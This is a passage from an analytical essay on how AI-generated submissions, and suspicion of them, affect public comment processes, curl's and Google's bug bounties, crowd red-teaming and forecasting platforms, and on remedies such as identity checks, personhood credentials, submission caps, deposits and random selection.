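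Federal agencies were discounting many genuine comments long before AI. The Brennan Center says it is well documented that regulators tend to set aside comments about values and preferences in favour of a few detailed technical ones, often from industry. Suspicion of AI can do more harm to a personal account in the writer's own words than to a form letter that would not have changed the rule anyway. Officials can no longer assume that unusual wording means somebody took the trouble to write it.

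In the South Coast case, the board voted the way the emails urged, even though the emails had made staff suspicious. If the emails influenced the vote, the board gave suspect messages too much weight. Plummer discounted the opposition only afterwards, saying that CiviClick's involvement "calls into question the validity of the opposition." At least two of the senders were real people who confirmed that they had written, and thousands more may have been genuine. Many accounts now describe the batch of emails that includes their objections as fake.

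Some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that may be AI-generated, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). In California, Cabaldon's bill became law on 30 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) excludes AI systems from the "persons" who may comment or request public records, and allows agencies to use a verification tool to check for AI. It also bans using AI to pretend that a real person contacted an agency. People may still use AI to help with their own comments, as long as they do not send far more than an ordinary person would.

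The First Amendment Coalition, a free-speech group, opposed the bill because an agency might declare that a real person was an AI and leave their comment out of the record. Lawmakers added the protection for people who use AI after the coalition raised its concerns, but agencies still have to decide which comments come from people using AI. Most California laws take effect on 1 January of the following year, so there is no record yet of how agencies use this one.

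## Bug bounties, crowd red-teaming and forecasting

A maintainer can check a bug report by reproducing the bug, and a forecast can be scored once the outcome is known. An official who doubts that a public comment is sincere usually has no way to find out. The author's identity should therefore matter less for bug reports and forecasts, and contributors should have less reason to leave because they suspect that others are machines.

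### Checking a bug report

The best-documented bug bounty of the AI period is that of curl, a free tool and software library for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and leader, estimates in *The pressure* (2026) that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations. In *Do excellent vulnerability reports* (2026), he tells prospective reporters that their age, experience and employer don't matter, and that it rarely matters to the security team whether a person or an AI found the flaw. Most reports come from people the project has never dealt with, many using pseudonyms.

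Reproducing a flaw doesn't settle how serious it is, though. In late 2025 a researcher reported that curl could accept the wrong security certificate for a web address that begins with a dot. The bug was real and the team fixed it, but they declined to list it as a vulnerability because such addresses hardly ever occur. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which rules on such disputes and sided with curl only in June 2026. According to *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), reviewers with different expertise often disagree about subtle flaws.

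Checking also takes time, most of it spent on reports that turn out to be wrong. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg wrote that each report occupied three or four of curl's seven security volunteers and staff for half an hour to three hours each, which adds up to 1.5 to 12 hours of work. At the early 2025 rate of one genuine report in twenty, the team spent 30 to 240 hours for every vulnerability it confirmed. Some members had only about three hours a week for the project.

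A team this short of time is tempted to judge a report by its style before testing it, and then the author's apparent identity matters again. The bounty platform Bugcrowd warns against this in *sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation*, saying that attempts to detect AI text produce too many false positives and that some of the best research now uses AI.

### Why curl stopped paying

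curl's bounty began in April 2019. HackerOne hosted it, and a scheme called the Internet Bug Bounty supplied the money. By July 2025 the programme had led to 81 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $90,000 in rewards, but the reports were getting worse. Stenberg classed about 20% of that year's submissions as "AI slop", meaning low-quality machine-written reports, and only about 5% described a genuine vulnerability.

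Most of the invalid reports were therefore not obvious AI slop. Stenberg called some of them "human slop", though he often suspected that AI was involved in those too. He added that the effect on the team was the same either way. The team's problem was the workload, and knowing that a person had written every word would not have reduced it.

In January 2026 he announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that payments would stop at the end of the month. The program had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each. He blamed AI slop, a decline in other reports, and reporters who exaggerated their findings but rarely helped to fix anything. He also thought researchers might have found most of the easy flaws in the first five years.

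curl was not typical. HackerOne's figures showed its reports rising sharply over the previous four quarters, while numbers at other open-source projects that paid for bugs, such as the programming tools Ruby, Node.js and Rails, were flat or slightly down. Stenberg suspected that the money was a large part of the explanation, but that doesn't account for the difference between curl and other programmes that also paid.

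### Better reports, and far more of them

Stenberg wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026) that reports to curl had fallen substantially by late February. However, the project had moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub when it ended the bounty, so some people may not have found the new channel. The project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards, and the reports changed.

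| Period | Reports to curl | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Less than half the 2025 rate | About 15% | Yes |
| 2025 | About two a week in the first half, then more | Below 5% | Yes |
| March to May 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate, or more than one a day | 15–16% | No |

In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem, even though almost every report now showed signs of AI. When he asked other maintainers on social media, people from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, described the same trend. The poll was informal, but it suggests that the end of curl's payments was not the main cause. Better AI tools are a more likely explanation, since the number of reports doubled when there was no money to be earned.

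Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, and other posts from October and November, describes what followed. The project had received hundreds of reports in recent months, and every one involved AI to some extent. It had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities so far in 2026, nearly as many as the bounty produced in almost seven years. (The 2026 figure covers all sources, including companies that scan the code themselves.)

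Judged by its results, oversight of curl has therefore improved since machine-written reports became normal. It is harder to tell whether the same people are still doing it, because these figures cover reports, not reporters. Stenberg acknowledged in 2025 that ending rewards would make curl less attractive to some highly skilled professionals. The project still attracts newcomers. It credited 102 contributors of all kinds for its June 2026 release, 69 of them for the first time, and 85 for its September release, 55 of them for the first time.

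The work may also be becoming more concentrated. Aisle, a company that uses AI to look for flaws, has found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl in about a year, more than any other group or individual ever has. In the older bounties that Maillart and colleagues studied, no single researcher had found most of a programme's bugs. If a hobbyist gives up because Aisle usually finds the bugs first, the reason is that AI does the task better.

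AI scanners also add to the work of checking. In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers confirmed five. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs, and one as completely wrong, because the change it proposed would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

### The maintainers' month off

Accurate reports were harder on the maintainers than the slop had been, because the maintainers could not dismiss accurate ones. In May 2026 Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on security reports. His wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time, and he wrote that he might soon have to work less. The project then refused all vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August, except from customers with paid support contracts.

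The number of vulnerabilities fixed in each release shows the effect, though only roughly, because fixes lag behind reports. The release before the closure took eight weeks and fixed 18. The next took ten weeks, including July, and fixed nine. The one after that took only six weeks and fixed 22, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. Researchers had nowhere to send their findings during the closure, but someone who saw only these totals might conclude that they had lost interest in curl that summer.

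In a post as the closure ended, Stenberg wrote that the maintainers were relieved. Within days they had returned to features and documentation they had neglected for months, and he felt reminded of why they do open-source work. Their relief is consistent with congestion. Doubts about who had written the reports would not explain it, because by then the reports were mostly accurate and the team had said repeatedly that it did not mind AI.

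The closure carried a risk for everyone who uses curl. On 15 September an Anthropic researcher using the company's scanner reported the project's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023. If someone had found it in early July, they would have had to wait a month to report it. Stenberg had accepted this risk in advance and afterwards saw no sign that the closure had caused harm.

Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg attributes the change entirely to overload and admits that it gives attackers slightly more time to exploit those flaws. He hopes more people will share the work. In this case, a flood of AI reports has led the organisers to ask for wider participation.

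### Google and the Internet Bug Bounty

Google has had the opposite experience with report quality. On 1 October 2026 it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the bounty for its open-source software, which includes the programming language Go. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes the programme's rules page and Google's explanation that automated submissions had risen significantly, "the vast majority of which are not valid." Google had already warned in March about AI-generated reports of imaginary bugs, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026).

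Rewards had ranged from $100 to $31,337. Google still accepts reports about weaknesses in how it builds and distributes its open-source software (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). It has promised an update in early 2027 and suggests that researchers try its other programmes until then.

Google was still paying for reports and curl was not, so the contrast fits Stenberg's idea that money attracts junk, but the two programmes differ in many other ways. Google gave no figures in its statement and did not say whether honest researchers had already been leaving before the pause. They had not abandoned Google's bounties as a whole by 2025, when, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, Google paid out $17 million, more than double the amount four years earlier.

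Several smaller projects closed or cut back for similar reasons. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) quotes an estimate that a popular project used to receive two or three bug reports a week, and that some now receive hundreds at once. At two to eight hours each, a hundred reports would take one person five to twenty working weeks. heise online's *Due to AI* describes how Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended payments because of invalid AI reports. Nextcloud still accepts reports that people have verified by hand.

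One bug bounty's closure can also cause others. SecurityWeek reports that the Internet Bug Bounty stopped taking new reports at the end of March 2026 because of an influx of AI-assisted research. This shared fund had been paying the rewards for Node.js, which has no budget of its own for them, so the project stopped offering money too, according to Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. People who had been reporting flaws in Node.js for years could no longer earn rewards, whatever they believed about other researchers.

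### What honest reporters lost

Some researchers have also lost a way to report bugs. Node.js received over 30 vulnerability reports between mid-December 2025 and mid-January 2026, more than its team could handle. It responded by requiring a minimum score on HackerOne's measure of past accuracy, according to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). A bug report can be verified whatever the reporter's reputation, but only if someone reads it. The first version of the rule made an exception for newcomers, but since 19 February, researchers with no record have had to contact the team through a chat service instead of HackerOne.

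Demands for proof can exclude careful researchers as well. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, cite a case in which the security company GitGuardian reported private keys that had leaked online. The reviewers closed the reports without payment because GitGuardian had not shown that the keys could be exploited. Showing this would have required something close to a real attack.

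Oyama and colleagues also built a model of what such rules cost. Researchers and attackers race to find the same severe flaws, and a skilled researcher takes part only if the expected payoff covers the burden of complying with the platform's rules. The number of researchers n therefore settles where

π(n) = c.

Here c is the burden of the rules, and π(n) is a researcher's expected reward minus the effort of searching when n researchers take part. π(n) falls as n grows, because more people compete for the same rewards. If a platform raises c, researchers leave until π(n) rises enough to offset the increase. Attackers never use the platform, so the rules don't burden them.

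In the paper's main example, stricter rules cut the number of skilled researchers from about 26 to 9. Each of the nine searches harder, but total effort falls and attackers find more flaws first. If checking reports cost the software company nothing, its expected costs would rise by 9%. Receiving fewer reports saves the company more when checking is more expensive, so the rules become worthwhile once checking costs enough. These numbers depend on the values Oyama and colleagues chose. The model also has no spammers, since all reports about severe flaws come from skilled researchers, so it captures the harm strict rules do to honest people better than the benefit of keeping junk out.

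The researchers who leave in this model do not suspect anybody, but suspicion could affect participation in a bounty through the same equation, because each person acts on their own estimate of π(n). Someone who believes, rightly or wrongly, that hundreds of rivals are running AI agents will expect most of their own findings to be duplicates, which usually earn nothing. This fear has some basis, since Oyama and colleagues cite research showing that duplicate reports increased disproportionately when many more people took up bug hunting during the COVID-19 pandemic.

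Lower rewards may drive away fewer people than expected. A study of more than 3,800 months of activity in HackerOne programmes found that the supply of reports responded only weakly to the size of the bounty, and concluded that researchers are motivated mainly by things other than money. If recognition is one of their motives, public humiliation could deter them more than going unpaid. When curl ended its bounty, Stenberg said the project would continue to ban and "publicly ridicule" people who submitted AI slop, although he had written earlier that many of them seemed to believe they were helping. An honest beginner who trusted a chatbot's mistaken analysis could therefore be banned and ridiculed.

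### Crowd red-teaming

Red-teaming results are harder to check than bug reports. A language model may respond differently to the same request, so organisers may need to repeat an attempt many times to learn how often it works. Someone must also judge whether the output is harmful, because there is no crash or error message to confirm it.

For some harms it matters who is reporting. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, mentions two early bias bounties, one for Twitter's photo-cropping algorithm and one by the group Queer in AI for bias against queer people. An automated entry could expose a statistical bias in cropping. But if someone reports that an output demeans people like them, the organisers are relying partly on that person's experience, and a machine posing as such a person would mislead the organisers. Suspicion could therefore do more damage in this kind of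 red-teaming than in ordinary bug hunting, where it matters only whether the flaw is real.

Developers can run automated red-teaming themselves, so they need outsiders mainly to find what their own tools miss. A varied set of entries is therefore more useful to them than a large one. If suspicion or strict entry rules drove away the people with the most unusual backgrounds, a programme could receive as many entries as before but find fewer new problems.

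Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties that cover their AI systems. According to *FLARE-AI*, Anthropic's programme for model safety is open only to people it has invited. Participation in such a programme depends first on how many invitations the company sends, so a fall in participation would be poor evidence that people are withdrawing. Companies could provide better evidence by publishing how many invitees submitted anything and how many of those returned for the next round. They could then compare these figures between rounds that allow automated entries and rounds that do not.

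### Forecasting against declared bots

Metaculus, a public forecasting website, lets bots compete openly as bots. Forecasters there do not have to guess whether machines are taking part, so if they leave, suspicion is probably not the reason.

One reason could be that AI systems are starting to beat people at forecasting. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reported that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, which Wilson treats as a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but it had been 20 points in spring 2025.

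A statistical tie does not prove that the teams are equally good, but people who forecast because the public needed their judgment now have less reason to do so. Others may forecast because they enjoy it or want a record of their accuracy, and those reasons still hold even if a bot forecasts better.

Scores protect a forecasting platform from fakes better than they protect a comment forum. A platform that gives more weight to forecasters with good records will give little weight to a bot that forecasts badly, even if the bot poses as a person. Scores help less with newcomers, who have no record, and with questions about the distant future. Nobody can score a forecast about 2035 until 2035, so in the meantime readers have to rely on the author's record on other questions.

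If some people do leave, Metaculus could find out why. It could run similar tournaments with and without bots, assign people to them at random, and compare how many return. In the tournaments with bots, it could show half the participants a human-only ranking. If people leave because bots outrank them, those who see this ranking should return more often. If they leave because they think their forecasts are no longer needed, hiding the bots' scores should make little difference.

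### What a smaller crowd costs

The formula for a crowd's error, introduced at the start, makes it possible to estimate the damage if people leave. It comes from adding up how each forecaster's error varies and how each pair of errors varies together. With n forecasters there are n individual variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ² (counting each pair twice). The variance of the average is their sum divided by n²:

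[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

If the forecasters who leave are typical, the group loses little accuracy. With ρ at 0.3, a fall from a hundred forecasters to fifty raises the error variance from 0.307σ² to 0.314σ², and even a fall to ten raises it only to 0.370σ².

The result is different if they are not typical. Suppose the hundred forecasters belong to two camps of fifty, for example one that expects technology to change quickly and one that expects it to change slowly. Suppose also that errors correlate at 0.5 within a camp and at 0.1 between camps, so the average correlation is still about 0.3.

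| Who remains | Error variance, as a multiple of σ² |
|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.305 |
| 25 from each camp | 0.310 |
| 50 from one camp, none from the other | 0.510 |
| 5 from each camp | 0.350 |

Losing fifty people evenly from both camps hardly changes the error variance, but losing one whole camp raises it by two-thirds. Ten people drawn evenly from both camps do better than fifty from one. Losing a camp could increase the error even more than this, because the formula assumes that nobody is systematically biased. If one camp tends to guess too high and the other too low, their biases partly cancel only when both take part.

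Such an uneven departure is plausible, since Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that AI's involvement in a discussion mainly put off people who considered AI risky. If the same people avoided forecasting sites that allow bots, forecasts about AI itself would probably suffer most.

People can also improve a forecast when a bot is already as accurate as they are. Suppose the correlation ρ between any two people's errors is again 0.3. The bot's error variance is 0.3σ², slightly lower than that of the average forecast from the whole crowd of a hundred, and its errors correlate at 0.3 with each person's. The platform publishes the midpoint between the bot's forecast and the crowd's average.

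| Number of people | Error variance of people alone | Error variance of the midpoint with the bot |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.307σ² | 0.234σ² |
| 50 | 0.314σ² | 0.236σ² |
| 10 | 0.370σ² | 0.250σ² |
| 0 | None | 0.300σ² (bot alone) |

If ninety of the hundred people left, the error variance of the midpoint would rise by only 7%. If the last ten then left, it would rise by another 20%. In this example, a platform should focus less on its total membership than on keeping a small, varied group of people whose errors differ from the bot's.

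That benefit depends on people thinking for themselves. If the correlation between each person's errors and the bot's rose from 0.3 to about 0.54, and nothing else changed, adding a hundred people's forecasts to the bot's would no longer improve the result. This could happen without anyone leaving if forecasters began to ask a similar AI model for its estimate before giving their own.

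## What the evidence implies for the design of oversight

Organisers can respond to suspicion by checking who contributes, limiting how much each person sends, or changing what contributors believe about one another. Most of these remedies put some burden on honest people, so a remedy can drive away more contributors than the suspicion did.

### When a check is worth its cost

The small model from earlier gives a rough idea of when a check increases participation. With b = 0.8, d = 0 and 400 suspected machine entries, 400 of 1,000 people contribute. Suppose a check ends all suspicion but places a burden c on each person in time, trouble or worry. The number of contributors is then 1,000 × (0.8 − c), which is 600 if c is 0.2 and 300 if c is 0.5. The check increases participation only if c is below 0.4.

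That limit depends on how much suspicion there is. Without a check, the number of contributors settles at bN − M, where N is the number of potential contributors and M the number of suspected entries. With a check it is N(b − c), which is larger when

c < M/N.

The limit is lower if people have other reasons to contribute, or if only some of them are suspicious, because everyone has to pass the check.

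| Situation (1,000 potential contributors) | Contributors without a check | The check helps if c is below |
|---|---|---|
| b = 0.8, d = 0, 400 suspected entries | 400 | 0.40 |
| b = 0.8, d = 0, 100 suspected entries | 700 | 0.10 |
| b = 0.6, d = 0.2, 400 suspected entries | about 546 | about 0.25 |
| b = 0.8, d = 0, only a quarter of people think about bots, and they suspect half of all entries | 700 | 0.10 |

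A check also has to be convincing. If it costs 0.2 and people still suspect 100 of the 400 entries, the first crowd grows from 400 to only about 456, compared with 600 if the check ended all suspicion.

The model assumes that the check is equally burdensome for everyone. Suppose it is no burden for nine-tenths of people, but the other tenth cannot pass it because they lack the right documents. Participation would be 720, which looks like a success, but an entire group would be missing. The model also assumes that the burden is the same each time. A one-off check is a small burden for someone who comments every month but a large one for a nurse who comments once in her life. Finally, the model counts only contributors, but keeping out fake ratings or stolen names may be worth some loss of participation if it makes the results more accurate.

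### South Korea's real-name rule

Some of the best measurements of how identity checks affect participation come from South Korea. From July 2007, websites with more than 300,000 daily visitors had to use national registration numbers to verify people's identities before letting them post, though users could still appear under nicknames. The government wanted to reduce abuse and libel, so the rule is evidence of how much a check discourages participation, but not of how much it relieves suspicion of bots.

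*Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (Cho and Kim, 2012) studied a political forum on a large portal where people used nicknames. The table shows monthly averages.

| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| People posting (60 days either side) | 1,943 | 1,871 |
| Posts (60 days either side) | 20,083 | 18,132 |
| People posting (six months either side) | 1,626 | 3,870 |
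| Posts (six months either side) | 18,269 | 44,473 |

In the short term, the number of people posting hardly changed, but they wrote about 10% fewer posts. Over six months, both numbers more than doubled. South Korea elected a president that December, and Cho and Kim conclude that political events mattered more than the law. *Real Name Verification Law on the Internet* (Cho, 2013) also reports a short-term drop and no long-term effect.

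However, a total can stay steady even when people leave. Of the people who had posted on the nickname forum in the month before the law, 31.2% posted again in the month after it, compared with 37.4% at the same time of year in 2006. On a newspaper's forum that already displayed real names, the return rate was higher than in 2006 (53.9% against 42.6%). The law may have driven some people away while others took their place. The comparison covers only two forums and two years, so the difference could have other causes.

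Cho and Kim also report that people who had posted only once were especially likely to leave. But their regression compares these people with all of the previous year's users, and one-time posters are probably less likely to return in any year.

Most large sites had already verified users at sign-up, so existing members did not have to do anything new. If the law deterred them, it was probably because they feared the authorities could trace what they wrote. Even a quick check can have a high cost c if people fear it.

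The Constitutional Court struck down the rule unanimously in August 2012. According to Lee (2012), in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*, the judges said that it discouraged dissent because people feared punishment. Open Net's *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023) quotes the ruling at length. It says that users had moved to foreign sites, and that foreigners and overseas Koreans without registration numbers could not post at all. These are the court's judgments and not measurements of how many people left. (The Open Net article's author had testified in the case as an expert.)

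South Korea's real-name law had modest benefits. In Cho and Kim's short-term data, the share of posts containing swear words fell from 5.2% to 3.7%. Poynter (2012) cites a study by the Korean regulator that found a drop in malicious comments of only 0.9%. The stored identities also attracted thieves. Inside Privacy's *South Korea plans to end requirements for internet users* describes a breach in which hackers reportedly stole the details of 35 million of the country's roughly 50 million people, and argues that the law made the breach worse.

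South Korea still requires identity checks on message boards run by public bodies, which are the closest parallel to public comment. A man challenged the requirement after he was unable to post immediately on several of these boards in June 2019. Choi, in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*, reports that five of the nine judges upheld it in 2022, saying that posting on public boards requires more responsibility. The other four thought that anonymity needs the most protection where people discuss public affairs.

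### Proving personhood without giving a name

A site may only need to know that an account belongs to a real person, not which one. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose a form of proof of personhood that would show only this. An issuer, such as a government office, first confirms offline that the applicant is a real person who does not already hold one of its credentials. It then issues a credential, which the applicant stores on a phone.

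When that person joins a forum, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the phone holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The forum receives a pseudonym that works only there. If the person tries to open a second account with the same credential, the forum can detect and refuse the attempt. Forums cannot link the person's pseudonyms, even if they pool their records with the issuer's.

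This would address two of the Korean rule's problems, the fear of being traced and the large stores of identity data. But people have to believe the promise of privacy, and few can check the cryptography themselves. Some issuers might also put people off. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes a system that uses iris patterns to establish that each person is unique, and some people will not want a company to scan their eyes. The paper also warns about unequal access, effects on free expression and the power that issuers would gain. It favors competition among several issuers, but someone with credentials from three issuers might be able to open three accounts.

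A credential also cannot show who wrote a comment, because its holder can paste in a chatbot's answer or lend the account to a campaign. Credentials are therefore more useful for ratings and votes, where the main need is to stop one person from being counted many times, than for assuring readers that a personal story is true.

Some organisers have adopted or considered simpler checks. Since January 2026, arXiv, the largest server for research papers not yet peer reviewed, has required new authors to get an endorsement from an existing author. An academic email address used to be enough, according to Gault (2026). New authors don't have to show identity documents, but those who know nobody in the field will find an endorsement hard to get.

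The South Coast air district, which received the 20,000 suspect emails about gas heaters, is considering human verification for every comment. Kelly Hickler, a planning consultant quoted in Planning Magazine, prefers small checks such as asking for a ZIP code, because people may stay away if they fear a data leak. Giving a ZIP code is almost no burden for commenters, but it offers little protection against a campaign that already has people's names and addresses. A confirmation email would catch more stolen names if it went to an address the campaign did not control.

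### Labels and separate channels

Labels identify which contributions involve AI and leave readers to decide what to do about them. If readers trust the labels, they have less reason to suspect the unlabelled contributions. In the German Instagram experiment, people who saw some fakes labelled became slightly more likely to believe the unlabelled images.

The main difficulty with labels is that they depend on honesty or detection. If only honest people declare that they used AI, the label penalises them while undeclared AI text passes as human. The British judges who paid to destroy the bonuses of workers who had used a language model show how strong that penalty can be. People who need AI to take part would suffer most. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that these tools may be especially valuable to people with disabilities.

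Agencies cannot easily rely on detection instead. California's new law on AI and public comment allows them to use detection tools that meet the standards of the state's AI Transparency Act. According to the committee, these tools show whether a particular developer's system generated or altered audio, images or video. Most written comments are text, so the tools may do little to help agencies with the comments that worry them most.

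A separate channel for declared AI input gives people who run bots a legitimate way to contribute. Forecasting tournaments for bots are one example, and Community Notes is another, since it labels official AI writers and lets human raters judge their notes. Organisers can then measure the quality of AI contributions, and people with useful automated work have less reason to disguise it. Someone who wants to fake public support will still pose as a person. The channel may also drive away human authors if AI regularly submits before they do, so organisers could reserve some tasks for people or delay AI entries by a few hours.

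### Caps on submissions

A cap reduces congestion without requiring anyone to decide what AI wrote. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that month's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small proportion of authors took up a disproportionate share of the volunteer moderators' time (quoted in Gault). As a result, good papers could wait days or weeks.

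Submissions nevertheless reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, compared with average growth of about 2.9% a month over the previous two years. The cap did not stop the growth, but submissions might have risen even more without it. To judge whether the cap worked, arXiv would need to know whether the heaviest submitters now send fewer papers and whether moderators have caught up.

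A limit of two papers affects only people who would have submitted three or more, and some of them can avoid it. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that it applies to the person who submits a paper, not every author, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting. Avasthi (2026) objects that even rejected papers count towards the limit. She argues that it ties the pace of science to the number of volunteer hours and holds back researchers who use AI to do good work quickly.

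The same problem would arise in oversight wherever a few people do much of the useful work. On Community Notes, for example, giving every author the same low cap could remove many good notes. A cap that rises with an author's record would do less damage.

Caps also have to be low enough to matter. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, written in the early days of ChatGPT, describes a limit of 500 comments an hour for organisations that submit them automatically through Regulations.gov. At that rate, one organisation could send 12,000 comments a day, or 720,000 in a 60-day comment period, unless officials noticed and withdrew its access. The website also used a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, but Adler and colleagues consider CAPTCHAs inadequate against sophisticated AI.

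California's law is vaguer, requiring that a person's AI-assisted participation be "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation". The Assembly committee describes a British service, Objector, that scans planning applications and writes objection letters for people who live nearby. A couple built it after estimating that they had spent hundreds of hours fighting one proposal. The line is hard to draw here because Objector could overwhelm planning officers, but its users may be real residents with sincere objections who previously lacked the time.

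### Deposits and reputation

A refundable deposit makes mass submissions expensive while costing careful contributors little. Suppose a bug bounty takes $20 with each report and keeps the money if the report is wrong. Someone who is right 80% of the time loses an average of $4 per report, while someone submitting chatbot guesses that are right 5% of the time loses $19. An honest beginner who is right 30% of the time loses $14, so the deposit would discourage newcomers almost as much as spammers. It would also exclude people who cannot spare $20. Deposits suit work that organisers can check and pay for, but not public comment, because officials cannot reject a citizen's objection as wrong the way organisers can reject a bug report.

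Reputation requirements screen people by their past work instead of charging them money. Narayanan cites a study of five million cover letters on the job site Freelancer.com, which found that employers relied more on applicants' work history once AI made letters easy to write. The correlation between how well an applicant tailored a letter and whether the employer called back fell by 51%. Officials and moderators may react similarly, which would help people with a record and leave newcomers with no good way to stand out. For example, Node.js's minimum reputation score left new researchers needing another way to report bugs.

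Displaying someone's record can reduce participation. Kim, Han and Jiang (2022), in *The impact of comment history disclosure on online comment posting behaviors*, found that malicious comments fell after the South Korean portal Naver made users' past comments public without revealing their identities, but so did the total number of comments. The effect was stronger among older women. A public history makes it easier to tell a long-standing member from a new fake account, but it also lets strangers search years of remarks for something to attack. A site could reduce that risk by showing only a summary, such as the number of accepted notes.

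### Choosing participants at random

If organisers choose people at random from an official register and invite them, a bot farm cannot volunteer. Participants also know that the others were invited in the same way. If everyone invited takes part, a random sample of 1,000 people can estimate opinion to within about three percentage points, which self-selected comments cannot do, however many there are.

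Many people will decline to take part, and the result will be biased if those who distrust the organisers or the technology are the most likely to refuse. Organisers can partly correct this by paying participants and inviting more people from groups that respond less. Some participants may let a chatbot answer for them, so it is better to ask the most important questions in person.

Random selection works badly when organisers need rare knowledge. If one adult in 100,000 knows about a flaw in a proposed rule, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of including anyone who does, while an open invitation might reach several. Random selection also excludes everyone who is not picked, including people who care a great deal, and they may reasonably resent it if they have no other way to contribute.

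### What organisers tell contributors

Organisers influence suspicion through what they publish. The simplest improvement is to publish more informative counts than the inflated totals on Regulations.gov. An agency could report how many comments it received, how many were copies of a campaign letter, how many senders confirmed that they had written, and how many denied it. It should also report how many did not reply, since a handful of denials can otherwise lead to a headline about thousands of fakes.

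Verification could be optional. The man who challenged South Korea's rule suggested letting readers tell verified posts from unverified ones. In the model, only people who chose to verify would bear the burden. But if officials came to ignore unverified comments, people with reason to fear exposure would have to verify or lose their influence.

Organisers can also show contributors that someone read their work. An agency could name a few comments that changed the rule and explain what each one changed, or tell commenters which part of the final text answers their point. This should help keep people who would otherwise leave because they expect officials to ignore them. Contributions to Community Notes dropped when an accident hid all notes, which fits this idea. A generic thank-you message would probably do little, because it would arrive whether or not anyone had read the comment.

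Warnings about bots are riskier. In Zhu and Molnar's experiment, readers did not penalise an email's sender until the researchers raised the possibility of AI. In the small model, a warning that raised the share of suspicious people from a quarter to everyone would cut participation from 700 to 400. A warning might also prompt some people to join in. The net effect is unknown because the experiments on public comment have not compared a truthful warning with no warning.

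Concealing a problem with AI-generated input is also risky, because people who later discover it may trust the organisers less. A general warning such as "AI is flooding our consultation" invites contributors to doubt everyone. A specific statement is likely to do less harm. If organisers write "We removed 212 comments sent from one address and read the other 3,400", contributors can see how large the problem was and that staff dealt with it.

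Measuring suspected fake input sometimes gives a reassuring result. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025) examined about 260 million comments by more than six million Naver users from 2008 to 2020 and found that only a small subset of accounts posted highly repetitive, bot-like content. Those comments predate modern chatbots, and a search for repetition would miss fakes with varied wording. Still, repetitive accounts can be easy to notice without being common, so an organiser who has not measured their share should not assume it is large.

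Officials also need accurate figures, because suspicion can lead them to discount genuine comments. An exaggerated warning could discourage some honest people from commenting and give officials an excuse not to read the others' comments closely. Brookings notes, however, that federal law does not allow agencies to dismiss every comment as a possible fake.

### Public input on how AI behaves

These choices also arise when the public oversees AI. Suppose a company or regulator asks the public whether a chatbot should tell parents if a teenager mentions self-harm. There is no correct answer to check responses against, so the organisers mainly need to know what a wide range of people think and why. Random selection suits this better than an open form, because anyone with a stake in the result could submit many responses to the form under the names of invented parents.

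AI-written answers would be a particular problem here. If thousands of participants asked a chatbot how chatbots should behave and pasted in its reply, the company would mostly learn which answers its own or a competitor's model already tends to produce. A credential could not prevent this, because every participant would be real. Organisers could ask people to give their own view before they read any AI-written summary, and hold some sessions in person.

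How organisers process the answers may also affect who takes part. Planning Magazine reports that California is using AI to gather feedback about AI's effects on jobs. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that using AI in this way mainly deters people who consider it risky. If that holds for real consultations in California, the state could hear less from the workers most worried about AI. It could test this by randomly inviting some people to a version that only human staff read, then comparing who responds to each version.

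### Public reports of AI incidents

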